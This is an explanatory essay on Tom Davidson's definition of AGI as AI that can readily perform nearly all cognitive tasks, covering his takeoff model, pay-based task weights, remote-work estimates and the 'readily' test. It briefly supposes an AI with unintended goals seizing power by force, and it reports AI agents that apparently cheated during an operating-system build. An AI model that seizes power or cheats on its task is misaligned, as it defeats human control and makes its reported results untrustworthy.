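# AGI defined as a system or collection of systems that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks

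## Where the definition comes from and what it was written to forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, but definitions differ on what must match and how closely. In the full text of his long *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson defined it as "an AI system, or collection of systems, that can readily perform ~all cognitive tasks", where the tilde means "roughly". He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a funder with a programme on the risks of advanced AI.

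The definition is part of a forecast of takeoff, the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks (20%-AI) and AI that could automate 100% of them (100%-AI). Davidson (2023) presents the forecast in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the study's official summary. AGI requires only the ability to perform tasks. Automating a task requires slightly more, because there must also be enough computing power to run the copies that would replace everyone who does the task now.

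Davidson admitted that the 20% mark was fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. His takeoff starts earlier than the one in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which begins at human-level AI and ends at AI far beyond human level. Davidson thought the more important disagreement was about the period before AI reaches human level, when it is still weaker than people overall but hugely useful.

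The length of takeoff affects what a funder should support. A short takeoff leaves little time to act after the first clear evidence of danger, and little time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not dangerous themselves. It also gives the technology less time to spread, so fewer companies or governments would have it. In a long takeoff, weaker AI would change the world first, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in computer security, so detailed plans made beforehand might be less useful.

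### An economy made of tasks

Davidson's tool for the forecast was a growth model, a set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over time. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explained that such a model combines inputs, typically workers, their skills, capital (machines and factories) and the current level of technology, to produce output, which economists interpret as gross domestic product (GDP). Some of the output goes into new machines, which increases capital and output the next year. An input is endogenous when the model's equations determine how it changes, as they do here for capital. An exogenous input comes from outside the model, as when a modeller takes the future number of workers from United Nations population projections.

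Adding machines alone cannot keep growth going, because if the number of workers and the technology stay the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argued that growth once sped up through a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 in the richer countries, because families there became smaller as incomes rose. Growth has been fairly steady since. Davidson put it at about 3% a year for the world economy since 1900, a rate that doubles output every 20 to 30 years. AI that substitutes well for human workers could restore the loop, with more output paying for more AI systems instead of more people. If growth reached 30% a year, the economy would double every two or three years.

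Everything in this argument depends on how much human work AI can take over, and a model that treats labour as a single lump has no way to represent AI that does part of it. So economists divide production into tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, trace this literature back to a 1998 paper by Zeira. On a farm the tasks might include tilling the soil and planting the seed. The tasks stay the same while the methods change: people once tilled by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. In the equations of Jones and Tonetti, workers and machines can each do any task, with a productivity that differs from task to task:

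output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

A firm automates the task when a machine delivers more of it per dollar than a worker does.

Davidson gives a simplified example of the effect on the whole economy. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does at least as much of each as people did. The workers who did them move to the other half, so every remaining task has twice as many workers, and output doubles. In general, if AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), which is 1.25 for a fifth of tasks and 4 for three quarters. The formula breaks down at *x* = 1 because no human tasks are left to limit output. Output then depends on how many AIs the world's computers can run.

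Davidson built the larger Full Takeoff Model on this basis. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production equations, which cover goods and services, research on computer hardware and research on software. Each takes in capital, labour, computing power, the level of automation and a general productivity term. Labour and general productivity follow paths fixed in advance, but the results at each step set the capital, computing power and automation available at the next, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The research group Epoch AI coded the model, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own values.

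### Effective compute

In the Full Takeoff Model, *x* rises because developers train AI with more effective compute. Computing power for training comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, but a count of operations misses half the story, since better algorithms get more out of each one. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson gave the example that one FLOP with the software of 2025 might be worth ten with the software of 2020. For the largest training run at any time,

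effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If all three double, effective compute goes up eightfold.

Davidson used the algorithms of 2020 as the scale's fixed point. He assumed that some amount of computing power, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of that year, given two to five years for experts to experiment with it. Later improvements in software then only reduce the computing power needed. On this assumption, AGI is a higher point on the same scale as every weaker system, and the model can calculate the share of tasks that AI can perform from the size of the largest training run.

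In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft doubted that hardware and software simply multiply. The main evidence was a comparison of two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The reviewer calculated that a projection from the largest runs of the time (about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) to Davidson's median requirement for AGI (10<sup>36</sup>) would understate the benefit of switching to the transformer by a factor of about 150. The reviewer also thought that some advances do not fit on the scale at all, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both objections are serious for anyone who relies on the model's dates, because they suggest that AGI could come sooner than it predicts.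 They do not affect the definition, since a share of tasks means the same thing however AI comes to perform them.

### Why tasks, and not minds or test scores

In these equations, AI matters only through the work it does, so a system that drafts a contract adds the same amount to *x* whether or not it is conscious. Similarity to humans does not matter either. Davidson expected AGIs to differ from people in ways that make them more productive: they could run faster, would not sleep or retire, and could hand easy tasks to smaller models.

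A system can meet the definition without having goals. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that AI might automate cognitive tasks without making plans of its own or understanding who holds power over it, and that such AI might be much less risky. Meeting the definition is therefore little indication of how dangerous a system is. Davidson could use his framework to predict when AI might be able to automate 30% of research and development, or add $10 trillion a year to world output, but he listed other milestones that it could not predict, such as AI that understands its own situation and AI with superhuman powers of persuasion.

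Test scores are unsuitable for a different reason. A benchmark, a standard set of test problems, usually measures one system on one narrow kind of task, but Davidson needed a single quantity for all AI systems together across all cognitive tasks. He knew of no straightforward way to measure this. The share of tasks had the advantage of fitting existing economic models of automation, and economists still pose the question in similar terms. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks what would happen if machines could do every task a human can, but more cheaply. However, nobody can look up the percentage, and Davidson himself warned that measures of this kind risked being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality".

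### How the wording changed

Davidson had already defined AGI in 2021, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimated the chance of AGI by a given year from little more than the length and scale of past research. That definition was stricter about cost, and the definitions in the 2023 texts also differ slightly from each other.

| Text | How much AI must do | Measured against | Further condition |
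|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 study | "virtually any cognitive task" | "any human" | costs no more than a human |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, footnote | "virtually all cognitive tasks" | what a human can do | none |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, main text | "~all cognitive tasks" | not stated | "readily" |
| Davidson, 2023 summary | "~all", "~100%" or "100%" | in places, "a human professional" | "readily" |

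Davidson dropped the condition on cost because he had come to think it made little difference. He reasoned that a common AI chip, the A100, rented for about $1 an hour and did roughly 100 trillion operations a second. A standard middle estimate for the human brain is ten times that, so a brain's worth of computation cost about $10 an hour, and the price was falling. He therefore expected AI to be cheaper than a person once it could do a task. This estimate assumes that an AI needs about as much computation as a brain, and one that needed far more for the same job would cost far more. Davidson himself noted that heavy demand could push the price of chips back up, and that a new ability might be very expensive to run at first, in which case the date when automation becomes profitable would be more informative than the date when it becomes possible. The definition also still takes cost into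 account through the word "readily", which requires the switch to AI to be profitable.

The standard of comparison also changed, from "as well as any human" to as well as a professional. Read literally, "as well as any human" means as well as the best person alive. A professional is a lower bar and a more natural one for a model of the economy, where the issue is whether AI could replace the person now paid to do the task. Davidson made a similar point about games such as chess. For his purposes, the relevant range of skill was the range among people who play for a living, not the much wider range that includes amateurs.

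From here on, unless otherwise stated, AGI means an AI system or collection of systems that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Nearly all" follows the 2023 wording, "~all", but the model's endpoint is a literal 100%.

### What AI could do and what it changes

Davidson chose the words "can perform" to define AGI by its abilities rather than its effects. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is the rise in what AI systems can do as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the rise in their effect on the world, from significant to the scale of the industrial revolution. The measure from 20%-AI to 100%-AI tracks capabilities takeoff. World output at the time was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to pay for labour. AI that could do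 a fifth of that work could add roughly $10 trillion a year, but it would count as 20%-AI even if it added nothing to output.

AI's effects on the world could come more slowly or more suddenly than its abilities grow. If regulation and worries about safety kept very capable AI out of most workplaces and eased only over decades, a fast rise in ability would have slow effects. Or the rules might hold AI back almost completely until a system with goals its makers never intended took power by force, and the effects would come all at once.

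Davidson thought impact was probably more important than ability, and he reported some measures of it, such as the time it takes for world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year, but he trusted them less than measures of ability. A forecast of impact needs everything that a forecast of ability needs, plus assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and the labour of fitting AI into existing businesses. GDP can also mislead. Building a house takes materials and machinery as well as thought, so an increase from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than double. Economic statistics may also show little change until long after AI has acquired dangerous abilities. Obstacles differ by field too. A shortage of equipment might slow technological progress but still leave whoever controls AGI with a huge military advantage. Measuring ability lets a forecaster judge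 each field separately.

These are good reasons, but capabilities and impact are not fully separate in the model. Capabilities rise quickly partly because AI is already being used in AI research and chip production, which is itself an impact. Davidson expected few delays in those two fields because they do not deal with the public and so face less regulation and less resistance from customers. If he was wrong, his forecast of capabilities would be too fast as well.

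The clauses of the definition supply what such a forecast needs. "Cognitive tasks" identifies the tasks over which a percentage is calculated, which also requires a rule for how much each task counts. "Readily" separates tasks that AI could soon take over at work from those it can do only in a demonstration. "Or collection of systems" means that abilities spread across many programs count together. The model can then convert the share of tasks into a date, and one can test how much that date depends on requiring "nearly all" tasks rather than "all".

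## Which tasks count as cognitive and how they are weighted

The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of someone's work that "could in principle be done remotely or is done by the human brain". An accountant can work from home, so the whole job counts. Although moving a pipe does not count, Davidson uses the example of a plumber to show how much of a physical job does: taking in the sights and sounds of the fault, choosing a plan to fix it, and deciding second by second which movements to make.

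The words "second by second" make Davidson's definition more demanding than it first appears. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a more familiar division, counting perception, mobility and manipulation as physical and mathematics and logic as cognitive. The paradox, observed by Hans Moravec, is that things people do effortlessly, such as seeing and moving about, often take enormous computing power, while mathematics takes relatively little. The paper argues that if physical work takes enough computation, people could go on doing it, and earning from it, long after AI has taken over reasoning. Davidson's definition counts much of that computation as cognitive, so an AI that could prove theorems but could not work out how to free a stuck valve would still be unable to do some of a plumber's cognitive tasks.

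Davidson thought the remaining physical part of work was worth little. He argued that people pay a plumber mostly for knowing what to change and how, and much less for being physically able to follow instructions. The Full Takeoff Model therefore leaves out physical labour, and every task in it is done either by machines or by people doing cognitive work. He put cognitive labour's share of world output at 50%, the same as his figure for all labour, and admitted that this was too high for the world as a whole. He wrote that a better model would include a second process in which robots take over physical labour.

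Davidson's examples of tasks include proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof and giving medical advice. Each of these contains smaller tasks. An AI might list a drug's side effects correctly but miss the signs that a patient has stopped taking it, and it would be hard to say whether it can give medical advice. Davidson avoids this problem by counting only the smallest subtasks, each of which AI either can or cannot perform. Partly performing a large task then means performing some of its subtasks. But nobody has a list of these smallest subtasks, and the databases that economists use describe only much broader tasks.

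### The weight of a task

A simple count of tasks would depend on how finely someone had divided the list, since splitting one task in two would add to the total. Davidson uses pay instead:

weight of a task = pay that everyone earns while doing it ÷ all pay that everyone earns

A person's earnings from a task are the time spent on it multiplied by hourly pay. In the model, all human work is cognitive, so all pay is pay for cognitive work. Splitting a task now also splits its weight, so the total stays the same.

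In a hypothetical economy of two people, one earns $50 an hour and splits a 40-hour week equally between drafting and meetings. The other earns $25 an hour and spends 40 hours a week entering data.

| Task | Hours | Pay earned | Weight | Weight if data entry pays $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 20 | $1,000 | 33% | 42% |
| Meetings | 20 | $1,000 | 33% | 42% |
| Data entry | 40 | $1,000 | 33% | 17% |

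Data entry takes half the hours but has only a third of the weight. If its wage falls to $10, its weight falls to 17%. An AI that can only enter data would then drop from above the 20% mark to below it, even though the AI hasn't changed.

Pay approximates a more exact measure, the effect of a task on output. Davidson asks how much GDP would rise if people did 1% more of the task. If the answer is 0.2%, the task's weight is 0.2, on a scale where the weights of all tasks, including those that machines do, add up to 1. The two measures agree if the economy uses its workers and machines efficiently, because employers then pay workers what each hour of their work adds to output. They differ wherever pay depends on something else, such as a legal minimum wage or a local employer that faces no competition for staff. Pay also differs greatly between countries, so an hour of data entry in a rich country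 can count for several times as much as the same hour in a poor one.

Davidson weights research and development tasks in the same way, using the pay of the people who work in that field. An AI that writes code could therefore cover a large share of software research but only a small share of the whole economy.

### What one per cent is worth

Labour's half of world output is about $50 trillion a year, so 1% of tasks by weight is worth about $500 billion a year, and 20% is worth the $10 trillion mentioned earlier.

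The figures are rough, and Davidson named errors in both directions. Many tasks include some physical labour that AI would not do, which makes the estimate too high. AI would probably be cheaper to run than the people it replaced and would do more of each task than they did, which makes the estimate too low.

The $10 trillion may seem to conflict with the formula 1/(1 − *x*), by which automating a fifth of tasks raises output by at least a quarter, or $25 trillion. That formula leaves out machines and buildings. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, they account for half of output:

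output = capital<sup>0.5</sup> × cognitive labour<sup>0.5</sup>

If cognitive labour rises by a quarter and capital stays the same, output rises by about 12% (a factor of √1.25), or $12 trillion. This is close to the simpler estimate.

### Why the weights stay at 2020 values

As machines make a task cheap and plentiful, its value tends to fall as a share of total income, while tasks that remain hard to speed up account for a larger share. Economists call these shifts Baumol effects, after William Baumol. Davidson's examples are food production, which has shrunk as a share of the economy, and healthcare and education, which have grown. He points out that automation still raises total output, even though the automated tasks make up a smaller share of it.

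These changes can be very large. Farming made up most of the output of many pre-industrial societies, according to Epoch AI, and makes up 1–2% of it in the United States today. Farm machinery would therefore count as having taken over much of the economy's work under the old weights, but at most 2% under today's. If Davidson updated the weights every year, AI could take over one task after another while the percentage hardly rose, because each task would lose weight as AI took it over. With fixed weights, the percentage rises only when AI can do more.

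Automation does not always shrink an industry's share of the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of British textiles, whose share grew during the Industrial Revolution after powered looms and spinning machines were introduced. The result depends on how easily the cheaper product can replace other things. Davidson's model assumes that cognitive tasks follow the pattern of farming, whose share of the economy shrank as it was automated.

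The history of farming also suggests an objection, which Davidson raised himself, that people have already automated more than 70% of the tasks done in 1700 without growth exploding. He replied that this automation happened slowly. Automating 90% of tasks should multiply output per person by at least ten, which is only about 1% growth a year if it takes 300 years, but more than 20% a year if it takes ten. Past automation also always left people something to do, which full automation would not.

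The year 2020 was chosen for convenience. Davidson's forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses values from 2022, and a footnote in the full report mentions 2021. A year or two probably makes little difference, but a decade or two might. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer proposed defining the percentages with weights from 2000 or 2010 and checking whether the model still predicted similar dynamics. The reviewer's example was machine translation, which may have an artificially low value today because it has become so cheap and reliable. Weights from 2000 would give AI more credit for it. The reviewer was "not in love with" any of the suggested tests, but this one directly checks whether the choice of year matters. If the forecast changed a lot, part of it would come from that choice and not from anything about AI.

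### New tasks and unpaid work

Work that did not exist in 2020 has no weight, however many people do it now. For instance, hardly anyone in 2020 earned a living by supervising AI agents that write software. This omission is serious because new tasks are central to economists' explanations of why human work survives. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's research, in which automation pushes people out of some tasks while new tasks can restore demand for their labour. Even if AI could do everything people were paid to do in 2020, there might therefore still be paid work that only people could do.

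Davidson agreed that the objection had some force, and answered it by treating a new task as a new use for an old one. On this view, supervising AI agents is a new use for giving instructions and checking other people's work, which people already did for pay in 2020 and which has now become more valuable. The Full Takeoff Model can represent this by adjusting one parameter, ρ (rho), in the CES production function it uses to combine tasks. This parameter sets how far more of one task can make up for less of another. Lowering ρ makes automated tasks lose importance faster, while the tasks still left to people gain importance.

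He gave a similar answer to the objection that AI will make entirely new ways of working possible. He would treat these as extra output from tasks that AI already does, and would raise ρ. The two answers therefore change ρ in opposite directions. If AI creates a lot of new work for both people and itself, no single value of ρ can represent both effects properly.

The reviewer raised the harder case of cognitive tasks that humans could never do, and asked how difficult it would be to add them to the equations. These tasks have no weight in any past year because nobody has ever been paid to do them. Davidson also said the computing power needed to train AGI should be enough for any new tasks. That is sensible, but it means the list of tasks for AGI can grow while the list used for the 20% mark stays as it was in 2020. He conceded that new tasks made him think the percentage "less useful and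 meaningful".

Davidson's framework also gives no weight to unpaid work. Explaining fractions counts when a paid tutor does it but not when a parent does, and looking after an elderly relative or running a local charity for free does not count either. The omission suits a model of GDP, since GDP leaves out most of this work too. It also matters less than it might, because most unpaid tasks have a paid counterpart somewhere. But "nearly all cognitive tasks" sounds like it includes everything people do with their minds, and the framework covers only what they do for money.

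### Can jobs be divided into tasks at all?

*The Agentic Economy* notes that estimates of automation risk based on tasks are often lower than those based on occupations. A job that looks easy to automate as a whole may still contain tasks that are hard to automate.

The weight formula also assumes that each task is independent of the others. Davidson accepted that this was not quite right, because automating one task often standardises the work around it, which makes the next task easier to automate. He suggested that a better model would make it easier for AI to reach 30% of tasks if it had already been able to do 20% for a few years. He expected this change to make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely, but he left it out because his other uncertainties were much larger.

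Some researchers try to account for the connections between tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lowers a task's score if the task needs people to coordinate several pieces of work, carry information from one to another, or handle unusual cases. An earlier measure of exposure to language models in effect treated every task as one AI could complete independently.

A deeper problem is that AI may change the tasks themselves. *Economic impacts of GenAI on structure of work* describes a worker who asks an AI to write a report, for which the AI first runs a statistical analysis. The analysis and the report used to be separate steps, but the worker now handles them as one task. When a firm chooses which steps to automate, it also decides what tasks its workers have. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies a similar idea to pay. In its model, a job's pay is the sum of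 the costs of the skills its tasks require. Managing a chain of steps done by AI has a different base wage from doing the steps by hand, so how much a step adds to the job's pay depends on how the firm chooses to do it.

Fixing the weights at 2020 values partly solves this problem, because what people did and earned that year is historical fact. But AI may not divide work into the same tasks as people did. Suppose the meetings in the two-person economy above were mainly about who would draft what. Once AI does the drafting, the meetings are unnecessary, and it is unclear whether AI can perform 33% of tasks or 67%.

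This complicates measuring the percentage more than using it in a growth model. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* also shows that if firms differ only in how effectively they use the same AI, their combined output follows a CES production function, the kind Davidson used. A model of the whole economy can therefore work reasonably well even if it doesn't describe any individual firm correctly.

### Estimating the weights from real jobs

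Davidson thought the percentage was meaningful even though it is hard to measure. In principle, researchers could go through the tasks that each person does in a year, record the pay for each, and judge whether AI could do it. A sceptic could treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale on which AI improves from its present level to AGI.

The usual source for such work is O*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks sponsored by the US Department of Labor. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) points out that researchers disagree on how to weight its entries. One well-known method gives full weight to the tasks that O*NET labels as core to a job and half weight to supplementary ones. By that method, language models could affect 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, which is hard to believe because the job consists mostly of massage. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* weights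 tasks by ratings of their importance. Davidson's formula requires weights based on time, because if a massage therapist earns the same hourly rate all day, each task's share of the pay equals its share of the hours. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* proposes time-based weights for this kind of calculation.

No study in this group measures the cognitive share of work directly. The closest estimates are of work that people can do remotely. In 2020, Dingel and Neiman classified nearly 1,000 O*NET occupations using survey answers about working conditions. They judged that a job could not be done at home if, for example, most people in it worked outdoors every day, or the average worker used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week. They concluded that Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Weighting jobs by pay raises the share to about 46%,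 because these jobs paid about 45% more on average than the rest.

Epoch AI looked at tasks instead of jobs. One of its researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, then checked a small random sample by hand. The model labeled about 34% of the tasks as remote. This figure is a share of listed tasks, not of hours or pay, so it is not a weight in Davidson's sense.

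| Estimate | What it counts | Remote share |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | US jobs that people can do entirely from home | 37% |
| Dingel and Neiman | US wages earned in those jobs | 46% |
| Epoch AI | O*NET tasks | 34% |
| Epoch AI | occupations whose top three tasks are all remote | 18% |
| Epoch AI | occupations whose top five tasks are all remote | 13% |

The estimates disagree, even though 34% and 37% are close. If 37% of jobs can be done entirely from home, far more than 13% of occupations should have five remote tasks at the top of their list. Epoch AI's explanation is that the studies had different purposes. Epoch AI wanted to know which tasks an AI that can operate a computer might soon take over, while the other study concerned work during a pandemic. Whether a task counts as remote depends partly on how much loss of quality people will accept, and in a pandemic they accept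 video appointments with a doctor that they might otherwise consider inadequate.

Even a perfect estimate of remote work would be too low for Davidson's purposes, because it would leave out the thinking in jobs that require someone to be present, such as a plumber's diagnosis. If cognitive work earned only 46% of labour's pay worldwide, as remote jobs do in the United States, 1% of it would be worth about $230 billion instead of $500 billion.

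It also affects how close an AI is to AGI. Suppose that remote jobs are entirely cognitive and that thinking accounts for half of the pay in all other jobs. Cognitive work would then account for 73% of US wages (46% plus half of the remaining 54%). An AI that could do every remote job and nothing else would cover 46 of those 73 points, or 63% of cognitive tasks. That is more than three times the 20% at which Davidson's takeoff begins, but well short of AGI.

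## When an AI can "readily" perform a task

An AI that could do every remote job would reach that 63% only if it could do the jobs "readily". Davidson set two conditions for this. Organisations must be able to profit from doing the engineering and changing the workflows so that AI can do the task in practice. They must also be able to make those changes within a year if they made them a priority. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, an AI does not meet this standard if people would first have to do a lot of work to restructure the workflow and prepare suitable inputs for it.

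Both conditions concern what would happen if organisations tried to use AI, so it could readily perform a task even if no organisation has adopted it. For example, a firm might pass up a profitable change because its managers have never heard of it or are busy opening a new branch. But an impressive demonstration isn't enough, because the AI has to work in an ordinary firm, with that firm's records and staff.

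### A worked case

Suppose an insurance firm spends $200,000 a year on wages for the people who sort its claims. An AI that sorts claims equally well would cost $40,000 a year to run. Connecting it to the firm's records and retraining the staff who use the results would take eight months and cost $120,000. The firm would then save $160,000 a year and recover the $120,000 in nine months, so the task meets both conditions.

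| Case | Yearly wages | Yearly running cost | Integration | Time to recover the cost | Can AI readily perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $200,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 over 8 months | 9 months | Yes |
| Slow integration | $200,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 over 18 months | 9 months | No |
| Low wages | $50,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 over 8 months | 12 years | Unclear |

The AI is just as good in the second case as in the first, and a sensible firm would still buy it. The only reason the task fails the "readily" test is that integration takes 18 months, perhaps because half the records are on paper.

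The third case depends on how long a firm may take to recover its costs, which Davidson did not specify. An interest rate could be used instead. A saving of $10,000 a year for ever is worth $200,000 today at 5% interest but only $100,000 at 10%, so spending $120,000 on the project is worthwhile at 5% but not at 10%. If the running cost halved after the first year, the firm would save $30,000 a year from then on and recover its outlay in under five years. But a firm that expected the price to fall might wait.

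Whether organisations act alone also matters. A software company could build the connection once and sell it to 20 insurers for $6,000 each. At that price, it would pay for itself in about seven months in the low-wage case. Davidson wrote of "organisations" in the plural, which is consistent with sharing the cost this way.

### What AI costs to run

Davidson set running costs aside when he measured what AI can perform, because he had estimated from chip rental prices that as much computation as a human brain does cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a 2,000-hour working year would cost $20,000, well below a professional's salary in a rich country. Heavy demand might push the price back up, but how far would depend on how quickly manufacturers could make more chips, which he had not analysed.

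His other caveat, that a new ability could be expensive at first, looks more serious given other figures in his work. AI often does better when it uses more computing power on a task, for instance by writing many answers and choosing the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to mathematics problems and picking one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Developers could therefore reach a new ability early by paying for a hundred times the computation, which would turn $10 into $1,000. His best guess for running AGI was also ten times the brain figure, at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second with the algorithms of 2020. At the same chip price, that is $100 an hour, which is more than most professionals earn. If the efficiency of running AI doubled every year, as he thought software for AI roughly did, the price would fall back to $10 in three to four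 years.

A more direct test is the price of a long task that AI has done. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, for $916.92. *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter on AI's place in the economy, examined the announcement. The agents processed 2.6 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, at about 35 cents per million. At Davidson's $10 an hour, $916.92 would buy 92 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. The agents therefore cost less than he estimated if one person would have needed longer than that to build the same system, which seems likely.

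The bill does not include people's time, however. Google said the job took a single prompt, but that prompt was many thousands of lines long, and the company did not report how many attempts it took to write. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, so the team added safeguards and started again. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that students often write simple operating systems as coursework and that Google did not check whether the agents had copied existing code. If an engineer on $100 an hour spent 80 hours on the prompt and the failed runs, that would add $8,000, almost nine times the agents' bill.

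On this evidence, Davidson was right that computation would be cheap, at least for software. The remaining cost that could make a task unprofitable is paying people to instruct the AI and check its results. In the insurance example, a checker who earns $100,000 a year and spends half of each week on the AI's work would cost $50,000 a year, more than the AI.

### What the test leaves unsettled

The same claims work might cost $200,000 a year in one country and $30,000 in another, where people would be cheaper than the AI. AI could then readily perform the task in the first country but not in the second, although Davidson treats each of the smallest tasks as something AI either can or cannot do. A simple fix would be to count only the pay of workers whom AI could profitably replace. But wages also change over time. If AI put many clerks out of work, those still employed might accept lower pay,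 and a task that AI could take over profitably at the old wage might no longer count as one it can readily perform.

"As well as a human professional" implies an error rate, but Davidson does not name one, and it would have to vary by task. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that driving demands far more reliability than drafting an email. Average accuracy is also not enough to show that an AI can readily perform a task. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. For example, two AIs might each sort 95% of a firm's claims correctly. If one fails only on handwritten claims, the firm can send those to a person. If the other fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything it does, so perhaps only the first would be profitable.

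The professional standard can also conflict with the profit condition. Many firms would buy a rough translation at a hundredth of the usual price, even if no professional translator would be willing to sign it. On Davidson's wording, the AI cannot perform that task because it does not match the professional, yet firms may still use it instead of the professional.

Laws raise a similar difficulty. A guide to Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis of AI as Normal Technology lists malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the things that stop doctors from handing decisions to chatbots. If such rules counted, a parliament could change what AI "can" do without any change to the AI itself. Leaving them out is more consistent with Davidson, who treated regulation as delaying AI's impact, not its capabilities. The profit condition then means that the change would be profitable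 if the law allowed it.

Customers' preferences are harder to set aside. If policyholders disliked dealing with an AI so much that the insurer lost $170,000 a year in profit, any accountant would count that loss, and it would exceed the $160,000 saving. In some work the preference is also part of the task, because a person who pays for a sympathetic human listener does not get the same service from a machine, however good its advice. Davidson gives no rule for such cases.

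Perhaps the most important gap in Davidson's conditions is that they limit how long the integration engineering may take but do not require people to do it. People now do much of this work. The guide to AI as Normal Technology describes OpenAI engineers working directly with farmers and with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit AI into decisions about spraying pesticide. If AI did half the engineering in the slow insurance case and cut the time from 18 months to nine, the task would pass, even though the AI was no better at sorting claims.

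Allowing AI to do the integration work makes the one-year limit easier to meet as AI improves. Better programming skills would then raise the percentage of tasks AI can readily perform in accounting, law and medicine at once, because AI could build its own connections to old records in each field. Forbidding it would keep the test stable but make the answer less useful, since a real firm would use AI for the integration if that were cheaper. Some delays would remain in either case, because staff would still have to learn the new routine even if an AI rewrote the database overnight.

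### Why whole jobs might fall almost together

The difficulty of integration also affects the order in which AI takes over work. Davidson's example is giving a presentation, which involves learning about the subject, planning the talk, writing it, checking it for errors and delivering it. An AI might be able to write the talk from a plan in the right format, but somebody would have to produce that plan, which could be as much trouble as writing the talk.

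In the *Takeoff speeds report* he turns this into a toy model with 100 small tasks. Each larger task, called a job here, needs 90 of them. AI learns the small tasks one by one in random order, and firms cannot use it for any part of a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. If each job's 90 tasks are chosen at random, the shares are as follows.

| Small tasks AI can do (of 100) | Jobs in which firms can use AI for at least part of the work | Jobs AI can do completely |
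|---|---|---|
| 85 | under 1% | 0% |
| 87 | 12% | 0% |
| 88 | 34% | 0% |
| 89 | 71% | 0% |
| 90 | 100% | almost 0% |
| 98 | 100% | 1% |
| 99 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

AI is useful in almost no jobs until it has learned the 85th small task, but by the 90th it is useful in all of them. Full automation is even more sudden, because nine jobs in ten need whichever small task AI learns last and so become fully automatable only at that final step.

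In the model, requiring that AI "readily" perform tasks also delays the 20% mark. If every small task had the same weight and integration were free, AI would reach 20% after learning 20 of the 100 small tasks. With the barrier to partial use, it passes 20% only after learning 88, leaving just 12 to learn. This is a reason to expect a smaller effective FLOP gap, the multiple of effective compute that separates 20%-AI from AGI.

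The one-year limit strengthens the effect because it rules out slow reorganisation. Given decades, firms could reorganise their work so that an AI able to do only half of a job's small tasks was worth using. Partial use would then begin, on average, at about the 50th small task instead of the 89th. Under Davidson's definition, such an AI cannot readily perform the work because the reorganisation takes too long. He granted that a very long takeoff would give firms time to reorganise, but his model suggested that AI would cross even a large gap in less than 20 years.

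Davidson gave this argument a weight of four out of five among his evidence on the size of the gap. That seems too high, because the suddenness comes from two numbers he invented and did not measure, the 90 tasks in each job and the 80 that AI must master before it is useful. He also cites 2018 research by Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning but few consist entirely of them. Programming is a clear case of AI taking over part of a job. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare such work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI has compressed the middle layer, while people still do the other two. Firms were able to use AI before it could do eight ninths of a programmer's job.

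### What slow adoption shows

If AI can readily perform a task, a firm that tried using it for that task could profit within a year, so one might expect many firms to have tried. If few have, either the AI is not good enough or something other than its ability is holding firms back.

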